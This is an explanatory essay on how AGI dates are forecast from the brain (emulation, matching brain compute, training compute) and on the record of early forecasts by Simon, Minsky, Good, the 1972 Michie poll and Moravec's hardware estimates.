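# AGI predictions based on brain emulation, and the record of overconfident AI timelines

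## How a date for AGI can be derived from the brain, and how such a date is judged

On July 22, 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate the human brain in a computer within ten years. Ten years later no such simulation existed, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019).

Markram promised a simulated brain, which is not quite the same as an intelligent machine, but his claim resembles many others. Since the 1950s, researchers, inventors and futurists have predicted when a machine will be able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many of these forecasters took the brain as their guide because it is the only working example of general intelligence anyone can examine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*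 (2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud, who first used "AGI" in a 1997 paper, also compared it to the brain. He meant systems that, among other things, "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".

People plan around these dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, notes that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. Governments have very little time to prepare if those forecasters are right, but anyone who staked money or policy on the date will have done so for nothing if they are wrong in the way Markram was.

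### Three routes from the brain to a date

A forecaster can treat the brain as something to copy, as a measure of how fast a computer must be, or as a guide to how much computation training a machine takes.

Copying means reproducing a particular brain in software. Engineers would have to map the brain's wiring, record how its cells behave, and run a model that combines the two on a large enough computer. If the copy worked, it would presumably think as the original did, and nobody would need a theory of intelligence first. To predict a date this way, a forecaster has to pick a level of biological detail, assume that it is enough, and guess when microscopes, recording methods and computers will each reach it. The latest of those three dates is the forecast for AGI.

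The weakest part of the plan is the choice of which details to copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review of the field by five researchers (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), leaves open which details a faithful copy needs. It might need the brain's non-neuronal cells, the many chemicals that change how neurons respond, or specific proteins. The report also predicts that the mapping of large brains will be well ahead of the recording of their activity. Modellers would then have to infer what a neuron does from what it looks like, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

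Matching compares computers with the brain on speed alone, leaving out the biology. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called it the most common way to get a date from a trend. The forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs per second (a brain-compute estimate), then extends the trend in computer prices to the date when a machine that fast would cost a reasonable sum. Operations are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

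If the brain performs B operations per second, an affordable computer today performs C, and the speed of affordable computers doubles every d years, then an affordable computer will match the brain in d × log₂(B/C) years. If today's computer is 1,000 times too slow and speed doubles every two years, the wait is about ten doublings, or 20 years. If the estimate for the brain was itself 1,000 times too low, the wait becomes 40 years. Because the formula uses a logarithm, even enormous errors in the brain estimate change the date by only a few decades, which can make the method look more exact than it is. Muehlhauser noted that published estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and with a two-year doubling time each order of magnitude shifts the date by between six and seven years.

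He gave examples from a 2015 post by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Under one set of assumptions, sometime between 2027 and 2055 an AI would be able to compete on cost with a person earning $100 an hour. A second set put the key date between 2042 and 2087, and a third put it around 2019.

The larger assumption in matching is that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought that software would be the bottleneck. By 2016, computers had probably had the processing power of a honeybee's brain for a good while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors and found its own energy. Some forecasters add a few years to allow for the difficulty of the software, but he judged that every such allowance he had seen was based on intuition. He put very little weight on the approach. He found it a bit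 interesting that its dates agreed with those in expert surveys, though he suspected that many of the experts already knew the hardware extrapolations.

Training is the newest of the three routes. To train a modern AI system, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, example after example, until the outputs are good. The computing work this takes is a total, measured in FLOP, whereas the brain estimate is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. For example, an arbitrary rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, sustained for a billion seconds (about 32 years), comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The forecaster needs a figure for the brain's rate, a rule for turning that rate into a training total, and the belief that known learning methods would produce AGI if somebody paid for that much work. Trends in chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and developers' budgets then give the year in which somebody could pay. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast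 from "biological anchors" is the most influential example. This route partly answers the objection about software, since training produces the software, but it adds another multiplier that nobody can measure directly.

### What would count as AGI

Nobody can check a date from any of these routes unless the forecaster also says what is supposed to arrive. Expert surveys often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider whether this was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

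*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, counted a machine as HLMI if it could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser tried to make that definition more precise. His machine must handle 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, perform at least as well as the median worker in each, need no more than six months of training for the job, and cost no more than 10,000 times what the worker costs. Each of these numbers is debatable, but a forecast that used them could be scored. He found that forecasts rarely included a definition this precise.

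Others define AGI by mental abilities rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper splits cognition into ten abilities, gives each a weight of 10%, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The equal weights are a choice, and other researchers might have given memory more weight and speed less.

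The forecast date depends heavily on how the question is worded. Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two should arrive at about the same time. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. The questions differed in a few other ways. For instance, respondents asked about full automation first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

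Sarma and colleagues point out that a predicted date for AGI is also ambiguous because it could refer to when a capability first exists (perhaps only inside the company that built it), when people use it widely, or when it changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

If AGI is loosely defined, a forecaster can therefore avoid admitting that a prediction failed, and critics can deny that it came true. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. More evidence about the model could not have settled that argument.

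### Simulating a brain and emulating one

Predictions about copying a brain have a similar problem with the word "simulate". Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, which people often confuse. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

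Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

They also set a minimum for calling something a brain emulation at all. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists the requirements:

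- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome constrains it. A connectome is a map of the neurons and of the synapses, the junctions through which they signal to one another.
- It includes a diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single electrical unit and ignore its shape.
- It runs at the timescale on which neurons fire, which is a matter of milliseconds.

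A model that meets all of these is only a candidate, and researchers still have to test how faithful it is to the animal by comparing its predictions with recordings. The definition of "whole brain" is also unsettled. In the report, Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the neurons, but on the website they set it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) sets further requirements for calling an emulation biologically faithful, including neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and a virtual body.

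The distinction between simulation and emulation determines whether some predictions failed. Research groups have used large computer clusters to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with heavily simplified neurons. A prediction of "a simulation with about as many neurons as a human brain" could therefore be called a near success, but a prediction of an emulation could not. Forecasts by matching or by training don't require an emulation, only a machine that does the work.

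### Deadlines, medians and probabilities

Markram promised a result by a certain year. Such a deadline is easy to check, but it doesn't show how sure the speaker was. A probability for a given date is more informative. For example, the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The median date is the year at which the probability reaches 50%, though newspapers tend to quote it as a deadline. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% probability to 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 2037 for the general public. An expert with a median of 2030 thinks the milestone is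 as likely to come after 2030 as by then, so its arrival in 2033 would not by itself show that the expert had made a mistake.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year at which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named the year and 34 years away when they named the probability. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally to get the published date of 2047, and they do not know which version is more accurate.

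### Overconfidence, base rates and scores

A forecaster is overconfident when the ranges she gives are too narrow. This differs from optimism about AI, in the sense of expecting it soon, which if mistaken puts the date too early. Suppose she answers twenty questions with a range of years for each, and says she is 90% sure that each range contains the true year. About eighteen of the ranges should contain it. If only ten do, she is overconfident, whether the true years she missed fell before or after her ranges. Someone certain that AGI will take at least a century may be just as overconfident as someone certain that it will take five years. The remedy is a wider range. Muehlhauser's own 70% range in 2016 ran from 10 to 120 years, or from 2026 to 2136, and he called even that unstable.

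A forecaster can take a sensible starting probability from the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. If 12 of 40 earlier predictions came true, the base rate is 30%, and the forecaster would start there before asking what is different this time. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and choosing it is the hard part. A new forecast of AGI could be grouped with all predictions about AI, only with those by AI researchers, or with extrapolations of computing trends in any field, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in each group.

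The Brier score is one way to compare forecasters. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI system a 90% chance of winning a certain contest this year, and another gives it 60%. If the system loses, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. If it wins, they score 0.01 and 0.16. If the first forecaster keeps saying 90% about events that happen only half the time, her average score will be 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time.

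### Why only early dates have failed so far

Predictions can only be scored against an outcome, and people don't agree on one for AGI. This makes the record lopsided, because until AGI arrives, a prediction can be shown to be too early but not too late. Suppose five people in 1970 predicted AGI by 1980, 2000, 2020, 2040 and 2060. By October 2026 three of those dates have passed, and on the view that AGI has not arrived, all three were too early. If AGI arrives in 2030, the other two will have been too late, by 10 and 30 years. If it arrives in 2100, all five will have been too early. In both cases, the record in 2026 contains the same three failures, all of them too early.

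A count of failed AGI dates cannot show that all such dates are too early, because a date that is too late cannot fail until AGI arrives. The count does show that particular people were wrong, and if they were nearly certain, it is evidence that they were overconfident. The count also depends on how AGI is defined. Someone who holds that AGI already exists would count every prediction that it was still decades away as a failure for being too late.

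Predictions of narrower milestones are a better test of forecasters than predictions of AGI, because they can prove too early or too late, and many can be checked within a few years. However, Sarma and colleagues caution that a good record on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

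## The first AI researchers' forecasts, 1957 to 1973

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that within the same period computers would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

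The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1957. The other predictions are harder to score because Simon did not say who would decide whether a theorem was important or which critics counted.

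He was vaguer still about general intelligence, giving no year but saying that "in a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In a companion to his 2016 study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) found many early predictions and read them in context. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what some of the famous predictions claimed.

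### Simon and Minsky

Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he predicted how people and machines would divide the work by about 1980. He used the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, which holds that each party does the jobs at which it is relatively best, even if the other could do all of them. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some problem solving that follows no set procedure, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact.

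For this reason Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. Simon did not predict that machines would do every job more cheaply than people, which the usual survey definition of HLMI requires. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep one even if machines could do everything. The context therefore doesn't change Simon's prediction about what machines would technically be able to do, and that prediction was wrong.

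Marvin Minsky of MIT was more cautious at first. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but the word "may" makes his forecast almost impossible to score. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that put the deadline between 1992 and 1997.

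At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky also said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704, a 1950s computer. Minsky was open to the idea that only the right program was missing, whereas in forecasts based on matching the brain's computing power, hardware is the last thing to arrive.

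John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, probably had similar expectations. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that such a machine would take "five to 500 years" and some conceptual breakthroughs. In 2006 he said the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually treated as the start of the field, had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought".

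### I. J. Good's date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave the brain a larger part in his forecasts. He made his first estimate in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which became Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said engineers could imitate the physiology of the brain, or they could analyse intelligent activities and program a computer to perform them. He pointed out that they might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

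Good guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years. The guess assumed that someone would build such a brain within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The difficulty was the number of neurons, about five billion in the human cerebral cortex alone. But he expected that within ten years there would be small, cheap electronic units that might be a million times as fast as neurons. He also thought engineers could choose their designs intelligently, whereas evolution was wasteful and blind. He did not show how he got from these considerations to 20 years.

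In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that with many times the money, engineers could then reach the level of a human baby, and with slightly more, that of a baby Newton. They would educate the machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would advance explosively. His guess for all this was 1978, at a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or between about $50 million and $5 billion. He based the cost on the brain's roughly ten billion cortical neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), but added that it might be an overestimate because electronic components would be so much faster than neurons. He also said that his expectations might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though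 he thought the odds were against one.

Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a more demanding goal, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He also considered simulating every neuron of a brain. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, this would cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than a small fraction of that. He wrote that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would probably attract large grants for further development, which suggests that he no longer expected the machine itself by 1978.

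Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected the machine within a few decades. According to Muehlhauser, the article's forecast was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

| Year of the statement | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In about 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 |
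| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) |

The 1958 lecture's twenty-year forecast gave 1978, the same date as the 1962 forecast. The 1965 statement is compatible with a best guess of either 1978 or 1994. Between 1962 and 1970, the predicted date moved sixteen years later, from 1978 to 1994. Some of this may be due to the changed wording, although the machines predicted in 1962 were already supposed to take over the hardest problems in science.

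Good never said how sure he was of his ranges, so nobody can score them exactly, but even the latest year in any of them, 2004, passed without such a machine. His predictions about the method were better. He expected the machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network, learn partly by reinforcement, and be fluent in ordinary language, which is a fair description of the language models of the 2020s.

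### The disputed quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, though he may never have made it. It appeared in Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke, and then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful, and that many of them said they needed 15 years.

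According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". He said that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that estimate before 1981, so Minsky may have been remembering a later opinion.

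Darrach got other things wrong. He misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, as "Shaky" throughout, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He claimed that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that the robot could barely negotiate a straight corridor. Darrach opened with an eyewitness account of the robot searching for a block and pushing it off a platform, but Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said his team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

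The quotation should not count as one of Minsky's failed predictions, because he denied it when it appeared and the rest of the article is too unreliable to outweigh his denial. The reporter, though careless, may still have quoted him correctly, and Minsky had a reason to disown the line. His 1967 forecast is a clearer example of a failed prediction, since he wrote it himself.

### What 67 computer scientists expected in 1972

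The founders' quotations do not show what their colleagues thought. The best evidence on this is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, reported it in *Nature* in February 1973, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The question was when there would be computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level:

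- 27% expected them within 20 years.
- 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% expected them to take more than 50 years.

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Almost three quarters of the group expected to wait more than twenty years. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts compared these answers with the usual story that early researchers were overoptimistic. The median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost every later survey she knew of, where the median was typically thirty to forty.

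The poll apparently gave respondents only five options, so Grace suspects that some whose estimate was 35 years may have rounded up to 50. She counted 63 respondents, while Michie reported 67. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. AI Impacts adds in *Michie Survey* that Michie described little of the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

Fifty years from 1972 was 2022. If AGI has not yet arrived, almost 60% of the group expected it too early, though they did not think it was imminent. Nobody can yet say whether the others were right.

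The poll therefore contradicts the claim that everyone in the field was wildly optimistic, at least by 1972. It cannot show what the same people would have said in 1960, before they had seen more than a decade of slow progress. The only evidence from those earlier years is published statements, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not discuss how soon human-level machines would come. He thinks doubters may have had less reason to write about it. Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys, and that the poll's respondents far outnumber the other pre-1980 predictions in the main database of public predictions. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) attributes the early excess of optimism to "a handful" of forecasts. But some of the field's most eminent people made those forecasts, so anyone who deferred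 to the leading experts would still have been badly misled.

### Why the optimists believed it, and what went wrong

The optimists could point to working programs. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written one that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs played a fair game of checkers, designed small electric motors to a customer's specifications, or learned to tell an O from an A. Licklider reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that a geometry program worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors.

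Some of the results looked like insight. Good described a computer's proof that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Given a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB, the program compared it with itself read backwards, as BOA. Side OA matches OB, side OB matches OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the two triangles are congruent and the angle at A equals the angle at B. Good thought that some computer proofs were better than any the programmers would have come up with.

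Many researchers also believed that chess contained the core of intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled, in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, that the early researchers expected to find a few great principles behind all intelligent behaviour and thought they could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else. If so, a program that played like a champion would be most of the way to general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Good had already noted in 1965 that much of what looks like imagination in chess is routine for a master, and that a computer could beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap.

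The early programs mostly worked by search, trying sequences of steps until one solved the problem. With b choices at each step, there are bⁿ sequences of n steps. Ten choices give 1,000 sequences of three steps but ten billion of ten steps. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

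Simon and Newell addressed this problem with heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a program away from unpromising steps. If a good heuristic cuts the ten choices at each step to three, there are only about 59,000 sequences of ten steps, which a computer can manage, but still about 200 trillion sequences of thirty steps. The heuristic delays the explosion without preventing it, so success on a small problem is weak evidence about a large one. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called the mistake of generalizing from small problems to large ones the "first-step fallacy". The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered visiting MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and finding it in a state of "explosive growth". When he joined a few years later, researchers were finding that methods from the simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

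Common-sense knowledge was the other obstacle. Darrach gave the sentence "the dog in the window had hair but it fell out". A reader knows that the hair fell out, but grammatically "it" could also refer to the dog or the window. Researchers had to write that knowledge into a program by hand. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, if Darrach quoted him correctly, said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb "she didn't have it for lunch".

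### The people who doubted it

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop and was sympathetic to the field. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes at length, he expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but much less from simulating the brain at the level of its neurons. The brain had some ten billion neurons, he wrote (the modern count is 86 billion), and the simulated networks of the day had a few thousand at best. Even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them. Without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, he expected no spectacular results from this approach for a decade or two.

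Good had started from a similar count of neurons, and in his 1959 report he suggested a possible answer to the wiring problem. Engineers could connect the artificial neurons partly at random and let the machine learn, which he thought might solve some design problems by "simply evading them". Learning did eventually become the way to set the connections in artificial neural networks, but it does not help someone copy a particular brain, so Shannon's objection still applied to that goal.

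Shannon thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, and he gave no date for AGI. He also warned that technology forecasts are more often too conservative than too bold, because people extrapolate in a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially. Muehlhauser finds Shannon's expectations reasonable in hindsight.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, did not claim to be an expert on computers. At the 1961 panel, McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was static, based on current machines and practices. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The question was fair because Minsky had set no deadline and so could not lose the bet.

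The most substantial critique came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 report for RAND called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but he made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time, which applied explicit rules to symbols. Muehlhauser compares some of Dreyfus's arguments to a cruder one by the librarian Mortimer Taube, who wrote in 1961 that translation takes intuition because the elements of different languages do not match one to one. Taube gave little reason to think that a computer could not have intuition. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus argued in more detail and with more success.

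Historians disagree about Dreyfus. Some accounts gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was a badly informed outsider whom the field had rightly ignored. Others, including *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), gave him much more credit. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged its criticisms largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Few AI researchers responded at the time, and those who did often misrepresented his arguments. Dreyfus criticized the field's methods but didn't offer an alternative date, so a reader who accepted his whole critique in 1965 would have expected rule-based programs to stall but would have had little idea when another approach might succeed.

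It is hard to know how convincing any of this would have been at the time. *AI prediction case study 1*, an analysis of the Dartmouth workshop, warns that hindsight makes past events look inevitable, as if everyone should have seen them coming. Muehlhauser tried to allow for this by imagining himself as an analyst in those years. He thought he might well have believed optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours and spent most of that time talking to them. After more than 40 hours, he thought, his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce.

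### Funding cuts and the boom in expert systems

Governments lost patience in stages. In 1966 an advisory committee in the United States found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had severe limits. Funding for research on neural networks, the approach Good had expected to succeed, then fell to almost nothing.

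Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more grant applications in AI and wanted a general view of the field. The Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill provided one in *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), which had a section on "Past Disappointments". The survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with comments by four other scientists, including Michie. The survey formed the basis for the government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Around the same time, DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its spending on AI.

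Many histories date the first "AI winter" from these cuts. But in his history of the field, which Muehlhauser cites, Nils Nilsson, one of Shakey's builders, described the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. In all these histories, most researchers knew by the mid-1970s how hard general intelligence would be and had become wary of predicting it.

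Excitement returned in the early 1980s over expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. R1, an expert system at the Digital Equipment Corporation, helped configure customers' computer orders and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers in 1981, Britain restored the funding it had cut, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

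Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but concludes that this second wave of hype was mostly about commercial products, not AGI. The 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to giving a computer genuine intelligence, but it was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Older researchers worried about a repeat of the 1960s. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, they coined the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues.

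The published forecasts support his reading. The collection of predictions he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain's, and none seems to have had much to do with expert systems.

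## Moravec and Kurzweil: dating AGI by when computers match the brain

In the 1970s Hans Moravec was writing a thesis at Stanford's AI laboratory on a mobile robot that could see. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) recalls that his computer needed hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy held that existing computers lacked only the right programs, but Moravec decided that they were about a million times too slow.

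Moravec described how his estimates changed over thirty years in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). For the first estimate, he counted the brain's switching operations and got roughly 10¹² per second. The computers that AI researchers used managed about 10⁶, so the field saw his figure as horribly pessimistic. But the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay in the magazine *Analog*, he argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years. They would have to connect about a million of the new microprocessors in an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars. Nobody funded the project, so the forecast was never tested.

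### From the retina to the whole brain

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec compared the eye with a robot. The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot-vision programs already did similar work. He gave the details of the arithmetic ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998):

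1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, or ten million detections.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion (10⁹) instructions per second to do the retina's job.

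Moravec's last step, in 1988, was to multiply his figure for the retina by 10,000 to estimate the whole brain's computation, which gave 10¹³, or ten trillion, operations per second. He later said he had scaled by the number of neurons. The retina has about 100 million, so a factor of 10,000 implies a brain of a trillion neurons, nearly twelve times the modern count of 86 billion. With the modern count, the same method gives slightly less than 10¹² operations per second.

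In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which means doubling about every two years. In *Mind Children*, he projected that if progress continued, a computer with the brain's speed would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030.

The formula for when computers will match the brain gives similar dates. In 1990 a $1,000 personal computer performed about a million instructions per second, ten million times too few to match the brain. Closing that gap takes about 23 doublings, so a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2025 if each doubling took 18 months, or in about 2037 if each took two years.

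### Whether Moravec predicted AGI for 2010

Moravec is often remembered for predicting human-level AI by 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has an imaginary Moravec make this prediction in a dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He uses the dialogue to argue that forecasts based on biology don't work.

But Moravec's 2010 date was for a supercomputer, and he didn't expect anyone to use one to create a humanlike machine. He asked why anybody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive real humans were available. By his own account, *Mind Children* predicted humanlike performance from personal computers "in forty years", or about 2028. In 1991 he expected robots with a reptile's abilities between 2000 and 2010, robots that could learn like small mammals in the following decade, and humanlike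 reasoning between 2030 and 2040.

Moravec's hardware forecast was right, and even a little cautious. Yudkowsky says a supercomputer first reached ten trillion operations per second in 2008, but Moravec noted that several had done so by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, which met his forecast for both speed and price about six years early.

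Anyone who took 2010 as the date for AGI was wrong. Moravec's own date has not yet passed, so the fairest criticism of him is about his timeline for robots. In 1998 he hoped for small robot vacuum cleaners on the mass market by 2005 and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010. The vacuum cleaners arrived on time, but the universal robots did not.

### The revised estimate of 1998

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's speed to 10¹⁴ in the 1998 paper. This time he scaled up from the retina by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the retina's speed of 10⁹ by 100,000.

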